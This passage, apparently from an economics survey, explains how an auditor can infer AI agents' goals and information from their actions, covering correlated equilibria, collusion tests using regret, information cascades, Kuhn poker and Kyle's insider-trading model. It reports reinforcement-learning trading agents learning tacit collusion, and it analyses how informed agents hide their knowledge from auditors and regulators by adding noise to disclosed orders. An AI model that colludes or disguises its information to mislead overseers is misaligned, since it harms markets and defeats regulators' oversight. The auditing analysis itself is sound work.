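In the market where each producer has a private and a public forecast, suppose the auditor knows that both forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 10, but doesn't know r, s or k. When demand is constant, the covariance between two producers' outputs is 1.6. This comes from the error in the public forecast, the only error they share, so each producer must be giving that forecast a weight of 1/8. The rest of the variance in each producer's output at constant demand, about 6.2, comes from the error in the private forecast, so its weight must be 1/4.

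As before, the ratio of the private weight to the public one equals the ratio of the forecasts' precisions multiplied by 1 − r. The forecasts are equally accurate and the private weight is twice the public one, so r = −1. The obedience equation for variances then becomes 21.9 = −15.6 + 37.5s, which gives s = 1, and the equation for averages gives k = 0.

Proposition 11 in Bergemann and Morris's 2013 paper establishes this for any pair of known forecasts. Recovering r requires both forecasts. If all the producers used a single public forecast, an observer would have no ratio to compare and could infer only s/(1 − r) from their outputs. For example, agents with r = −1 and s = 1 would respond to that forecast exactly as agents with r = 0 and s = 1/2 would.

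### One record, many goals

Now suppose that the auditor knows nothing about the forecasts. To keep the numbers simple, let actions and demand both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between an agent's action and demand is 0.6, and the correlation between two agents' actions is 0.5. The obedience equation for variances is then

1 = 0.5r + 0.6s.

The equation can't determine both r and s, because for every value of r below 1, some value of s solves it. In each case, k can be set to match the average action, and some pair of forecasts produces the whole record. The table gives four of these possible explanations of the record, with the forecasts calculated from a formula in Bergemann and Morris's proofs.

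| Interaction strength r | Weight on the state s | Standard deviation of private forecast's error | Standard deviation of public forecast's error | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 5.08 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.51 | 2.85 | 0.36 |
| −0.5 | 2.08 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 0.37 |
| −1 | 2.50 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 0.39 |

In every row, demand accounts for 36 percent of the variance in an agent's action, errors shared by all the agents for 14 percent, and private errors for 50 percent. If r is 0.5, the public forecast is almost worthless, but the agents use it because the others do. If r is −0.5, the public forecast is much better, but each agent uses it less because the others use it, which leaves the shared errors the same size as when r is 0.5.

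Bergemann and Morris call this an *attribution problem*. An action may follow the state closely because the agent cares a lot about the state or because it has precise information. If the auditor knew that the agents ignored one another, it could solve the equation to get s = 1.67. When r is also unknown, the auditor can't even tell whether the agents want to act alike or differently.

Proposition 12 shows that the auditor can still identify the sign of s, which matches the sign of the correlation between action and state, but not the sign of r. It also bounds s/(1 − r), the amount by which fully informed agents would move their actions for each unit of demand. In this example, that amount must be more than 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, but it has no upper limit.

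The economist Charles Manski described a similar problem in 1993. People in a group may behave alike because they influence one another, or because they share characteristics or circumstances, and an observer generally can't separate these causes using data on their behaviour. Manski found that the observer could separate them in a special case where people affect one another only through their behaviour. Bergemann and Morris show that this is impossible even in that case when the observer doesn't know what the people know.

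The auditor still has the lower bound on what each agent knows about demand, which is 0.36 in every row of the table, but the true figure may be much higher. If r were −9, the forecasts that fit this record would remove 59 percent of the uncertainty.

### What a known minimum of information adds

Even incomplete logs can help. Suppose they show that every agent gets a private forecast whose error has a standard deviation of 1.4 or less, though the agents may also have other information. In the table, the private forecast gets worse as r falls, so a limit on its error rules out low values of r. Here r must be at least 0.33, so the auditor can conclude that the agents want to move together. With such good private forecasts, agents that cared only about demand would share less error than these agents do, so these agents must be relying on common information to stay close to one another.

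A known public forecast instead sets an upper limit on r. If every agent sees a forecast whose error has a standard deviation of 2.5 or less, r can be at most −0.19. Agents that ignored one another would rely more on this forecast and share more error than the agents in the record do, so the recorded agents must be trying to differ from one another. If both forecasts appeared in the logs, no value of r would fit, and the auditor would have to question the assumption of equilibrium or the form of the payoffs.

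Propositions 13 and 14 generalise these calculations. The more precise the known forecast, the narrower the range for s/(1 − r), and a sufficiently precise forecast reveals the sign of r. (Proposition 14 as printed seems to require low precision, but its proof requires high precision.) Weaker knowledge may leave the sign undetermined. If the auditor knew only that the private forecast's error was at most 1.6, r could be anything above −0.28.

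### Estimates from auctions and shops

Economists have applied the same approach to real markets, where they usually don't see the state. They look for all the payoffs that are consistent with the observed actions under some information structure. Tamer and colleagues do this for auctions, where the unknown is how much bidders value the items.

Suppose an AI agent bids 40 in a series of auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. It wins half of them. A bid of 30 would have won 20 percent, and a bid of 50 would have won 80 percent. If each item is worth the same amount v to the agent, bidding 40 is at least as good as the alternatives when

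0.5(v − 40) ≥ 0.2(v − 30) and 0.5(v − 40) ≥ 0.8(v − 50).

So v must be between 46.7 and 66.7. The auditor doesn't need to know what the agent had learned about its rivals.

If the items differ in value and the agent is unsure what each is worth, as with oil fields, the same calculations apply only to the items for which bidding 30 or 50 instead of 40 would have changed the result. On average, the items that the agent won at 40 but would have lost at 30 must be worth at least 46.7, and those that it would have gained by bidding 50 must be worth at most 66.7. Tamer and colleagues' linear program combines all such comparisons between bids for all the bidders.

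Tamer and colleagues' method uses the whole distribution of bids. In one of their examples, the identified set is half as wide as earlier bounds by Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Morris, which hold for any distribution of bids. Tamer and colleagues also apply the method to auctions of offshore oil tracts. The same kind of program can give a range for revenue under new auction rules.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, study which supermarket groups operate in 484 local markets in northern and central Italy. They divide the companies into cooperatives, Italian independents and French multinationals. A group's profit depends on the size of the market, whether it has a large mall, which other groups are present, and a part that the researchers can't see. The researchers assume that each group knows its own profit conditions,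 but make no assumption about how much it knows about its rivals'.

The next table gives their 95 percent confidence ranges for how much one group's presence changes another's profit, in standard deviations of the unseen part of profit.

| Group whose presence affects the others | Any knowledge of rivals | Full knowledge of rivals | No private knowledge of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives | −5.30 to −1.11 | −2.40 to −0.73 | −0.55 to 0.47 |
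| Italian independents | −6.11 to −1.69 | −2.45 to −1.34 | −1.08 to −0.29 |
| French multinationals | −7.12 to −1.55 | −3.46 to −0.39 | 1.73 to 3.51 |

The assumption of full knowledge makes competition look milder. If a company opened a shop knowing that a rival would be there, the rival can't have hurt it very much, whereas if it didn't know, the rival may have hurt it a great deal. The assumption that companies know nothing in particular about their rivals gives the narrowest range for every group, but it also implies that the arrival of a French competitor raises profits, which Magnolfi and Roncoroni consider implausible. Their estimates under that assumption also require the unseen parts of different groups' profits to be unrelated, which may contribute to this result.

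The same companies often enter the same markets. If the model assumes that companies have full knowledge of their rivals, the unseen conditions that make a place profitable explain nearly all of this overlap, and the estimated correlation between different groups' conditions is 0.90 to 0.99. If the model allows any level of knowledge, the range is 0.36 to 0.96, because shared information can also make companies act alike.

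These differences affect policy. Magnolfi and Roncoroni consider removing the malls from eight small markets that have a mall but no large supermarket. If they assume the companies have full knowledge, the highest possible probability that at least two groups would enter rises by between 7 and 40 percentage points. Without that assumption, the change could range from a 42-point fall to a 24-point rise. Using data on grocery stores, Grieco (2014) also finds in *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* that restrictive assumptions about information can give qualitatively misleading predictions.

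### Using the fact that agents can change their minds

Koh (2022), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, gets narrower ranges by using the fact that rivals can see one another's choices. He studies where McDonald's and Burger King have restaurants in 54,940 urban US districts. In 2010, 74 percent of the districts had neither chain, 15 percent had only McDonald's, 6 percent had only Burger King and 5 percent had both. These choices rarely change. A district with a McDonald's had a 95 percent probability of still having one three years later.

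Obedience in a BCE requires that a company not want to change its action when it knows only that action and its own signal. Koh requires that it still not want to change after seeing what its rival did, because the rival's choice is informative. If McDonald's opens in a district that Burger King considered unattractive, Burger King may reconsider, since McDonald's has a reputation for good market research. Koh calls the outcomes that meet this condition *Bayes stable equilibria*.

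The table shows how much Burger King's presence affects McDonald's profit, again in standard deviations of the part that the researcher can't see.

| Minimum knowledge assumed | BCE | Bayes stable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.83 to 1.92 | −1.83 to 1.62 |
| McDonald's knows its own profit conditions | −4.85 to −0.17 | −0.89 to −0.14 |
| Both companies know their own profit conditions | −4.85 to −2.11 | No value fits |

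With no assumption about information, neither method can determine whether the companies hurt or help each other. Proposition 12 describes the same failure in a very different kind of game. Assuming only that McDonald's knows its own conditions is enough to determine the sign of that effect, and Koh's extra requirement narrows the range considerably. With that requirement, the data reject the common assumption that both companies know their own conditions, as long as the rest of the model is right. That condition matters because a mistaken formula for profits could also leave an empty set.

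Koh's method suits AI agents that post prices publicly and can revise them at almost no cost, if the prices have settled. It doesn't suit sealed bids, because a bidder that regrets its bid can't change it. The market must also stay the same long enough for every agent to have a chance to react.

### Colluding or sharing a forecast

When pricing algorithms raise and lower their prices together, a regulator may suspect collusion, but a shared forecast can have the same effect. Suppose many sellers of slightly different products use AI agents to set prices. An agent that charges p when the average price is P sells θ − 2p + P units, which cost nothing to make. Demand θ and the errors in the forecasts are distributed as before. A competing agent maximises its own profit by charging

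p = (E[θ] + E[P])/4.

If the agents maximise their joint profit, each also counts the sales that its higher price sends to the others. It then charges

p = (E[θ] + 2E[P])/4.

Collusion therefore raises r from 1/4 to 1/2 and leaves s at 1/4.

| Sellers' goals and information | Average price | Correlation between two sellers' prices |
|---|---|---|
| Competing, private and public forecasts | 33.3 | 0.88 |
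| Competing, one shared forecast | 33.3 | 1.00 |
| Colluding, private and public forecasts | 50 | 0.93 |
| Colluding, private forecasts only | 50 | 0.50 |

Correlation between prices is a poor test for collusion. Competing sellers that buy their forecasts from one supplier always charge the same price, while colluding sellers with separate forecasts charge quite different ones. A regulator that investigated the sellers with the most closely correlated prices would pick the wrong ones. Bergemann and Morris point out that shared information can also mislead a published test that takes correlated actions as a sign that play switches between several equilibria.

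The average price is better evidence because, like average output in the quantity-setting market, it doesn't depend on the forecasts. However, it varies with costs. If each unit costs 25 to make, competing sellers also charge 50 on average.

The auditor can get around unknown costs by looking at how prices vary, as long as costs don't change with demand. A constant cost affects only k, which drops out of the obedience equation for variances. If the auditor knows the demand curve, and so knows that s = 1/4, this equation gives

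r = (Var(p) − s·Cov(p, θ)) / Cov(p, P).

For the colluding sellers with both forecasts, this is (14 − 7.5)/13 = 0.5. For competing sellers with a unit cost of 25 and the same forecasts, it is (6.8 − 5.3)/6.0 = 0.25. The formula is correct whatever forecasts the sellers have and however they share them.

If the auditor doesn't know the demand curve either, it may be unable to tell collusion from competition from prices alone. Suppose customers switch between sellers less readily, so that an agent sells θ − 2p + P/2 units. Colluding agents then charge (E[θ] + E[P])/4, the same as competing agents in the original market, so their prices match every day if their forecasts do. The auditor needs data on sales as well as prices to find out how readily customers switch.

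An arrangement to share forecasts isn't proof of collusion either, because sharing can raise profits even when every agent competes. In the quantity-setting market with r = −1, a producer's information adds 10.9 a day to its profit. If all the producers pooled their private forecasts, they would know demand almost exactly, and the gain would be 12.5 each. This follows from Bergemann and Morris's Proposition 8, which states that full sharing is best for the firms whenever r is at least −1.

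When r is below −1, the firms want to be well informed without all doing the same thing. At r = −4 and s = 1, knowing demand exactly adds 2.0 to each firm's profit, while separate forecasts with errors of about 17.3 add 3.1. Firms that started with less accurate forecasts than these would do best to pool them through an intermediary that deliberately added different noise to each firm's report. Earlier studies considered only intermediaries that sent every firm the same report, and so concluded that firms should share everything or nothing. A data vendor that adds different noise to each client's report could be trying to keep competitors from all making the same decisions, though an auditor might suspect a scheme to disguise coordination.

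### Auditing with regret

An agent's *regret* is the amount by which some alternative rule would have increased its payoff on the same occasions, with the other agents' actions unchanged. The simplest version compares the agent's payoff with what it would have earned by always playing the best single action. A stricter version, *swap regret*, measures how much the agent would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it. The obedience condition rules out gains from these same wholesale switches, so an agent with no swap regret satisfies it.

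The choice between the two versions matters when the agent has private information. Suppose demand is strong on half the days and weak on the other half, and a seller with an accurate forecast charges 10 on strong days and 6 on weak days. The table shows what it would have sold at each price, given what the other sellers charged on those days.

| Price | Sales and revenue on strong days | Sales and revenue on weak days |
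|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 units, 100 | 0 units, 0 |
| 8 | 14 units, 112 | 3 units, 24 |
| 6 | 16 units, 96 | 8 units, 48 |

If its costs are zero, the seller earns an average of 74 a day. The best single price, 6, would have earned 72, so the seller has no regret by the simpler measure. But it would have earned an average of 6 more a day by charging 8 whenever it charged 10. Its good forecast hides that its price on strong days is higher than a competing seller would choose. Swap regret reveals this without the auditor needing to see the forecast.

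Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang use this stricter kind of regret, which they call calibrated regret, to define an audit for pricing algorithms in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). The seller may have any private information about demand, but the audit needs an estimate of how much the seller would have sold at other prices on the days when it chose a given price. The seller's algorithm can supply this data by sometimes trying other prices at random and recording how likely it was to choose each price.

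The auditor's conclusion still depends on the seller's costs. If each unit costs between 3 and 4.8, the seller in the table has no swap regret, because the extra sales at a price of 8 no longer justify the lower margin. An auditor who considers any cost in that range plausible has to accept that the seller may be competing. An auditor who knows that the cost is below 3 can reject that possibility. But high regret doesn't prove that there is an agreement, since an agent that is bad at setting prices will have it too.

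Regret can also help an auditor infer the goals of agents that are still learning. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos use data from Microsoft's search-advertising auctions to infer how much advertisers value a click, without assuming that the bidders have reached an equilibrium. For each possible value, they calculate how much the advertiser would regret not having made the best single bid throughout. Values that imply a lot of regret explain its behaviour poorly.

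In the auction example, values from 46.7 to 66.7 gave the agent no reason to prefer a bid of 30 or 50. If the auditor allows regret of up to 1 per auction, the range widens to 43.3–70. The method assumes that the advertiser's value stays constant and that its learning works reasonably well, but it assumes nothing about what the advertiser knows about its rivals. A well-informed bidder should earn at least as much on average as any single bid would have, so its information won't cause the auditor to exclude its true value. But the information can widen the range, because many wrong values may also imply little regret.

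Another reason to use BCE with AI agents is that it may describe the long-run behaviour of agents that learn from experience, even if they never work out an equilibrium in advance. Magnolfi and Roncoroni suggest this because procedures for reducing regret are closely connected to correlated equilibrium.

All these calculations hold the other agents' actions fixed. The seller that charges 10 on strong days may know that a cut to 8 would start a price war. It then has regret of 6 a day even if its price maximises its long-run profit. A regulator looking for collusion would want the audit to flag such a seller. But an auditor would be wrong to infer a poor forecast from its regret, because the seller knows demand and is allowing for its rivals' responses.

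## What changes when agents act in turn and expect to be read?

The seller that kept its price high to avoid a price war was anticipating its rivals' response. Rivals may also respond to what they infer from an action. If a well-informed agent buys, others may copy it, and an agent that expects this may try to hide what it knows. The theorems so far don't cover such responses because they apply only to a single round in which everyone acts at once.

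### When agents copy one another

Suppose AI agents decide, one after another, whether to accept the same contract. The odds are even and the stakes equal, as they were for the lone agent. Each agent has a private report that is right 70 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the other agents' errors. Each also sees the earlier agents' decisions, but not their reports. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used this model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* to explain why people so often end up doing the same thing.

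The first agent follows its report, so the second agent can work out that report from the first agent's decision. If the second agent's own report agrees, the second agent makes the same decision. If the reports conflict, they cancel out and the second agent tosses a coin.

The first two agents both accept with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if the contract is good and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it is bad. If they do, the third agent thinks the contract is good with probability 0.595/0.79, or 75.3 percent, before reading its own report. An unfavourable report would lower this only to 57 percent, so the third agent accepts regardless of its report. The fourth agent knows this, so it learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position as the third was. The same is true of every later agent.

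Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an *informational cascade*. Two early rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two agents disagree, their reports cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

| Number of agents that have decided | Cascade on the right decision | Cascade on the wrong decision | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
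| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.04% |

Eleven agents that pooled their reports and followed the majority would be right 92 percent of the time. The thousandth agent in the line is right only 75 percent of the time, because nearly all the earlier reports affected no one's decision.

An auditor who sees a thousand acceptances in a row learns no more about the contract than from the first two, and almost nothing about the other agents' reports. After two acceptances, there is a 60 percent chance that the third agent's report is favourable, and seeing that agent accept doesn't change this.

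The auditor could easily credit a late agent with too much private information. Over many contracts, the fiftieth agent is right 75 percent of the time, but its private report is right only 70 percent of the time, and an agent with no report could have left the same record. The lower bound from the lone-agent case still holds, but it covers everything the agent knew, including the other agents' decisions. The agents' decisions also match almost perfectly, so the agents seem to share a source.

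A late agent's conformity does limit how accurate its report could be. If the report were right 80 percent of the time, an unfavourable one would outweigh two acceptances, and the agent would sometimes reject a contract that earlier agents had accepted. If the agent never does so over many contracts, its report is right at most 75.3 percent of the time, provided it is equally accurate for good and bad contracts.

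Small differences in accuracy between agents matter a great deal here. If the first agent's report is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 percent of the time, the second agent always follows the first. The actions of the whole line then reveal only the first agent's report.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose that after a thousand acceptances someone publishes an unfavourable report that is no more accurate than the agents' own. The next agent will accept if its private report is favourable and reject if it isn't, so its decision again reveals its private report. One published report can end the cascade because the thousand acceptances contain only the first two agents' information.

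How much agents' actions reveal about their private reports also depends on which actions are available. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain that cascades usually don't occur when agents can choose any amount, because even a weak report then shifts the amount a little. But adding only a few options can make actions reveal less. In one of their examples, the state is 0 or 1, and an agent loses the square of the distance between its action and the state. With only 0 and 1 available, the first agent follows its report and loses 0.3 on average. If it can also choose 1/2, it does so whatever its report says, because it then loses only 0.25. Every later agent does the same, so no action reveals a report. With five evenly spaced options, the first agent chooses 3/4 if its report favors 1 and 1/4 if it favors 0, so its action reveals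 its report.

If there is no limit to how strong a report can be, some agent eventually gets one strong enough to break any wrong pattern, and the line settles on the right decision, though this can take a very long time. The survey adds that no data could distinguish reports that are very rarely extremely strong from reports that never are. An auditor who sees a long run of identical decisions therefore can't tell whether the agents have stopped using their reports or would still act on an exceptional one.

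### Hiding a card

The agents in the line have no reason to hide their reports, because later agents' actions don't affect their payoffs, but an agent with a rival often does. Game theorists call play *separating* if the agent takes a different action after each signal, so that its action reveals the signal, and *pooling* if it takes the same action after every signal, so that its action reveals nothing. An agent can also choose at random, with probabilities that depend on its signal, and so reveal part of what it knows.

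*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) solves a game that contains all of these possibilities. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 into the pot and get one card. The first player either bets 1 more or passes. After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and lose the pot. After a pass, the second player may bet, and the first player must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

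Kuhn found every optimal strategy. The first player can pick any α from 0 to 1/3. It bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α, and always passes with a queen. If it passes and the second player bets, it always calls with a king, always folds a jack, and calls with a queen with probability α + 1/3. The first player loses an average of 1/18 per hand, whatever α is.

The second player has only one optimal strategy. It always bets or calls with a king. With a queen, it never bets but calls a bet one third of the time. With a jack, it never calls but bets one third of the time after a pass.

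When the first player bets, it has a king three times in four and a jack once in four. At this ratio, a second player with a queen does equally well on average by calling or folding. If it calls, it loses 2 three times for every time it wins 2, an average loss of 1, and if it folds, it also loses 1. If the first player bluffed more often, the second player would always call with a queen, and if it bluffed less often, the second player would always fold.

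The ratio doesn't fix α, because the first player doesn't gain by betting more or less often. With a king, the first player wins 7/6 on average whether it bets or passes, since betting wins more from an opponent who calls with a queen and passing wins more from one who bluffs with a jack. With a jack, the first player loses 1 on average either way.

| α | Hands on which the first player bets | Chance that a bet means a king | Chance that a pass means a queen | Chance of guessing the card from the first action | First player's average payoff |
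|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | (never bets) | 33% | 33% | −1/18 |
| 1/6 | 22% | 75% | 43% | 50% | −1/18 |
| 1/3 | 44% | 75% | 60% | 67% | −1/18 |

At α = 0, the first player always passes, and an observer learns nothing about that player's card until the player has to call or fold. At α = 1/3, an observer who guesses "king" after a bet and "queen" after a pass is right two thirds of the time. The player does equally well in both cases. So an auditor who knows the rules, the payoffs and the deck, and knows that both players play optimally, still can't tell how much the first action reveals. The auditor needs to see many hands to estimate α from how often the player bets.

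A small change in the size of the bet can take the first player's opening action from revealing a great deal about its card to revealing nothing. Kuhn shows that if the bet is slightly smaller than the initial stake, there is only one optimal strategy. With a bet of 0.9 times the initial stake, the first player always bets a king and bets a jack 31 percent of the time. With a bet of 1.1 times the initial stake, it always passes, whatever its card.

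### Trading on a secret

A trader with inside information has a similar problem, because buying pushes up the price. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how much of that information others can infer from the price.

Suppose an asset is worth θ, which is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. One trader, the insider, knows θ and orders x units. Other traders place random orders that are independent of θ and add up to u, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. Market makers see only the total, y = x + u, and set the price equal to their estimate of θ given y.

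Suppose the price is 100 + λy, where λ measures how far an order moves it. The insider expects to pay 100 + λx, so its expected profit is

x(θ − 100 − λx).

This is highest when x = β(θ − 100), where β = 1/(2λ). The market makers' best estimate of θ moves with the total order by

λ = Cov(θ, y)/Var(y) = 100β/(100β² + 1,000²).

Substituting λ = 1/(2β) gives 100β² = 1,000². The variance of the insider's order, on the left, therefore equals the variance of the random orders, on the right. Half the variance in total orders then comes from θ, and the price removes half of the uncertainty about θ.

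In this example, β = 100 and λ = 0.005. If the asset is worth 110, the insider buys 1,000 units at an average price of 105 and makes 5,000. More random trading does not hide the secret better, because if the random orders double in size, the insider doubles its own order and the price still reveals half. Bulatov, Kyle and Livdan proved that this equilibrium is unique even if the insider's order need not be a straight-line function of θ, so here, unlike in Kuhn poker, knowing the game is enough to work out how much play reveals.

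The figure of one half applies to someone who sees only the price or the total order. An auditor who sees the insider's own order can divide it by 100 and recover θ exactly. The insider has no reason to prevent this, because the market makers never see that order.

An insider that can trade many times before θ becomes public spreads its orders out. In Kyle's model with continuous trading, the price incorporates the secret at a constant rate and reflects all of it by the end. The price incorporates it faster when insiders compete. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) describes earlier work by Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam in which several insiders know the same thing and compete to trade on it. With M such insiders and one round of trading, the price removes M/(M + 1) of the uncertainty, or 80 percent when there are four insiders.

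### What happens when the trader must disclose its orders

US securities law requires company insiders such as directors to publicly report their trades in the company's stock. In *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001) asked how an insider would trade if required to disclose each order before the next round of trading.

Suppose there are two rounds and the insider's first order is a fixed multiple of θ − 100. Once the order is public, the market makers think they know θ exactly, so they stop adjusting the price to new orders. The insider could exploit this by placing a misleading first order, then trading any amount at the wrong price in the second round. So no equilibrium strategy fully reveals θ in the first round.

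Instead, the insider adds noise to its first order. *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, gives formulas for a general version of the model. With the numbers above, the first order is 70.7(θ − 100) plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 707 units. If the asset is worth 110, the insider buys 707 units on average, but 16 percent of the time it sells, although it knows the asset is worth more than the price. Huddart and colleagues offer this as a new explanation for trades that go against the trader's own information.

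As in poker, the insider is willing to randomise because its options have the same expected profit. If the asset is worth 110 and the insider buys 1,414 units in the first round, it expects to make 7,071. Disclosure then moves the market makers' estimate to exactly 110, so the insider has nothing more to gain. If it orders nothing in the first round, it expects to make the same 7,071 in the second. Any other first-round order gives the same expected total.

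The next table compares two rounds of trading with and without disclosure. The figures without disclosure come from Gong and Liu's formulas.

| | Orders stay private | Insider discloses its orders |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty that the insider's first order would remove for someone who saw it | 100% | 50% |
| Uncertainty that the market has removed before the second round | 31% | 50% |
| Uncertainty that the market has removed once it sets the second price | 65% | 75% |
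| Insider's expected profit | 8,776 | 7,071 |

Disclosure helps the market learn faster and reduces the insider's profit, but it makes the order itself a worse guide to what the insider knows. A regulator who could already see every order privately would learn less from the first one if the insider had to publish it. A change in who an agent expects to read its actions can change how it plays.

The obedience test doesn't detect the added noise. An honest trader whose forecast removes only half of the uncertainty about θ, and who trades once to maximise that day's profit, would produce orders and prices with exactly the same distribution as the insider's in the first round. The auditor's lower bound of 50 percent is correct. But an auditor who also assumed that the trader was maximising that day's profit would rule out full knowledge of θ, because a trader who knew θ and cared only about that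 day would earn twice as much without the noise.

The first order is noisier when there are more rounds. With ten rounds, noise accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the first order, half in the ninth, and none in the last, when the insider has no future profit to protect. Later orders are therefore much better evidence of what the insider knew all along.

Yan and colleagues show that the insider also considers what it expects to learn later. If it will get a second piece of private information before the second round, and that piece is at least as important as the first, it adds no noise in the first round, because it expects to have a new secret to use in the second and doesn't need to save any of the first. Two trading agents that hold the same report today could thus leave quite different trading records if only one of them expects another report tomorrow.

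### Learning algorithms in such a market

Kyle's insider calculates its best order from a complete model of the market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied informed traders that have to learn what works. Their simulations replaced human speculators with reinforcement-learning algorithms, which adjust their behaviour according to the rewards it brings. Yang (2025), who discussed the work at a workshop, describes the setting as a generalised, endlessly repeated version of Kyle's market in which traders use a simple method called Q-learning.

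The algorithms learned to make profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent to collude, and the market became less efficient. This could happen in two ways. In one, the algorithms learned to respond to certain price movements with trades that punished any trader that had deviated. In the other, as Fair Observer reports, the algorithms had similar biases in how they learned. Such an algorithm holds back without anticipating any response from the others.

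Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, which the researchers say didn't exist. The objection matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but less for an auditor inferring information from orders, because the orders are smaller than they would be under competition, whatever we call the reason.

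Kyle's one-round model illustrates the size of the problem. Suppose four agents all know that the asset is worth 110. If they compete, each buys 500 units, and the price removes 80 percent of the uncertainty about the asset's value. If they act as one insider and split the order equally, each buys 250 units, and the price removes only 50 percent. Their combined profit in an average round rises from 4,000 to 5,000. An auditor who saw an order for 250 units and assumed competition would conclude that the agent valued the asset at 105.

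### When an informed agent should ignore its information

The insider's game ends when θ becomes public, but many agents face the same rivals repeatedly. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler asked how such an agent should use a secret if it plays for a very long time. They studied *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018) explains their answer and gives three small examples.

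Suppose one of two markets is valuable this season. An AI agent knows which one, while its rival thinks each is equally likely. Every day, the agent enters one market and the rival guards one. If the agent enters the valuable market while the rival guards the other, the agent earns 1 and the rival loses 1. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything. The rival sees which market the agent enters but doesn't learn the payoffs until the season is over.

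If the agent enters the valuable market every day, it earns 1/2 on average on the first day, when the rival has to guess. After that, the rival guards the valuable market and the agent earns nothing. If the agent instead tosses a coin every day, it picks the valuable market half the time, and the rival leaves that market unguarded half the time, so the agent earns 1/4 a day on average. Over 100 days, the agent earns a total of 1/2 by using its secret and 25 by ignoring it. It can do slightly better by ignoring the secret for 99 days and using it on the last, for a total of 25.25.

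For those 99 days, an auditor would find no connection between the agent's choices and the state, and so could not tell the agent from one that knew nothing.

In other games, the agent should use everything it knows from the start. Suppose the agent loses 1 to the rival if it enters the one dangerous market on a day when the rival attacks there. The agent can avoid that market every day and never lose anything. The rival learns from this which market is dangerous, but can't use the knowledge.

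Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both cases. Let p be the probability that the rival assigns to one of the two states, and let u(p) be the most the agent can guarantee itself per day if it ignores its information. In the guarding game, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when the rival is completely unsure and 0 when it is certain. In the danger game, u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is lowest when the rival is completely unsure.

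The agent can spread out the rival's beliefs by letting its actions depend on the state. For example, it can make the rival 75 percent sure of one state half the time and 75 percent sure of the other state the rest of the time. The beliefs must average p, because a rival that updates correctly can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction, but any spread that meets this condition is possible. The agent then gets the average of u over those beliefs. By the theorem, the best average it can reach this way, written cav u(p), equals the game's long-run value per day.

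If the graph of u bends downwards like a hill, as in the guarding game, any spread in the beliefs lowers the average, so the agent should reveal nothing. If it bends upwards like a valley, as in the danger game, the agent should reveal everything, which spreads the beliefs as far as possible.

The agent can't do better than this in the long run because it has only a limited amount to reveal. Renault bounds how far the rival's belief can move. With two equally likely states, the rival's probability for either state changes by at most 5 percentage points a day on average over 100 days, and by at most half a point over 10,000 days. So on most days of a long game, the agent must play almost as if it didn't know the state. The bound holds whatever strategy the agent uses, but both the rival and an auditor need to know the strategy to work out what each action implies.

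Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of the theorem to games in which players care about something other than their long-run average payoff. The most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u(p). But the rival may be unable to limit the informed player to that amount, so the game may have no single value.

In Renault's third example, the agent should reveal part of its secret. Each day the agent chooses between two actions, one of which matches the state. The rival has three responses, one specialised for each state and one general. With a specialised response, the rival loses nothing in the state that response is for and 4 in the other state. With the general response, the rival loses 2 if the agent's action matches the state and gains 2 if it doesn't. The agent gets whatever the rival loses.

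If the agent always matches the state, the rival learns the state, picks the right specialised response and loses nothing. The rival also loses nothing on average if the agent's action is unrelated to the state, because it can use the general response. If the agent's action matches the state with probability q, where q is at least 1/2, the rival loses an average of 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 with the general response and 4(1 − q) with the better specialised response. The rival picks the response with the smaller loss, so the agent does best by making the two losses equal. This gives q = 3/4, and the agent earns 1 a day.

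The agent has to make its random choice once, at the start, and then repeat the same action every day. If it made a new random choice each day, the rival could see which action came up more often and would soon know the state. An auditor who watches a single season therefore learns nothing more after the first day.

Over many seasons, the auditor would find that the agent's action matched the state three quarters of the time. The lone agent that accepted three quarters of the good contracts and declined three quarters of the bad ones had the same record. The auditor could rule out that the lone agent always knew the state, because it would then have had no reason to make mistakes. The same inference would be wrong here, because this agent always knows the state and its mistakes keep that knowledge valuable.

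## Do AI agents play in the way the theory assumes?

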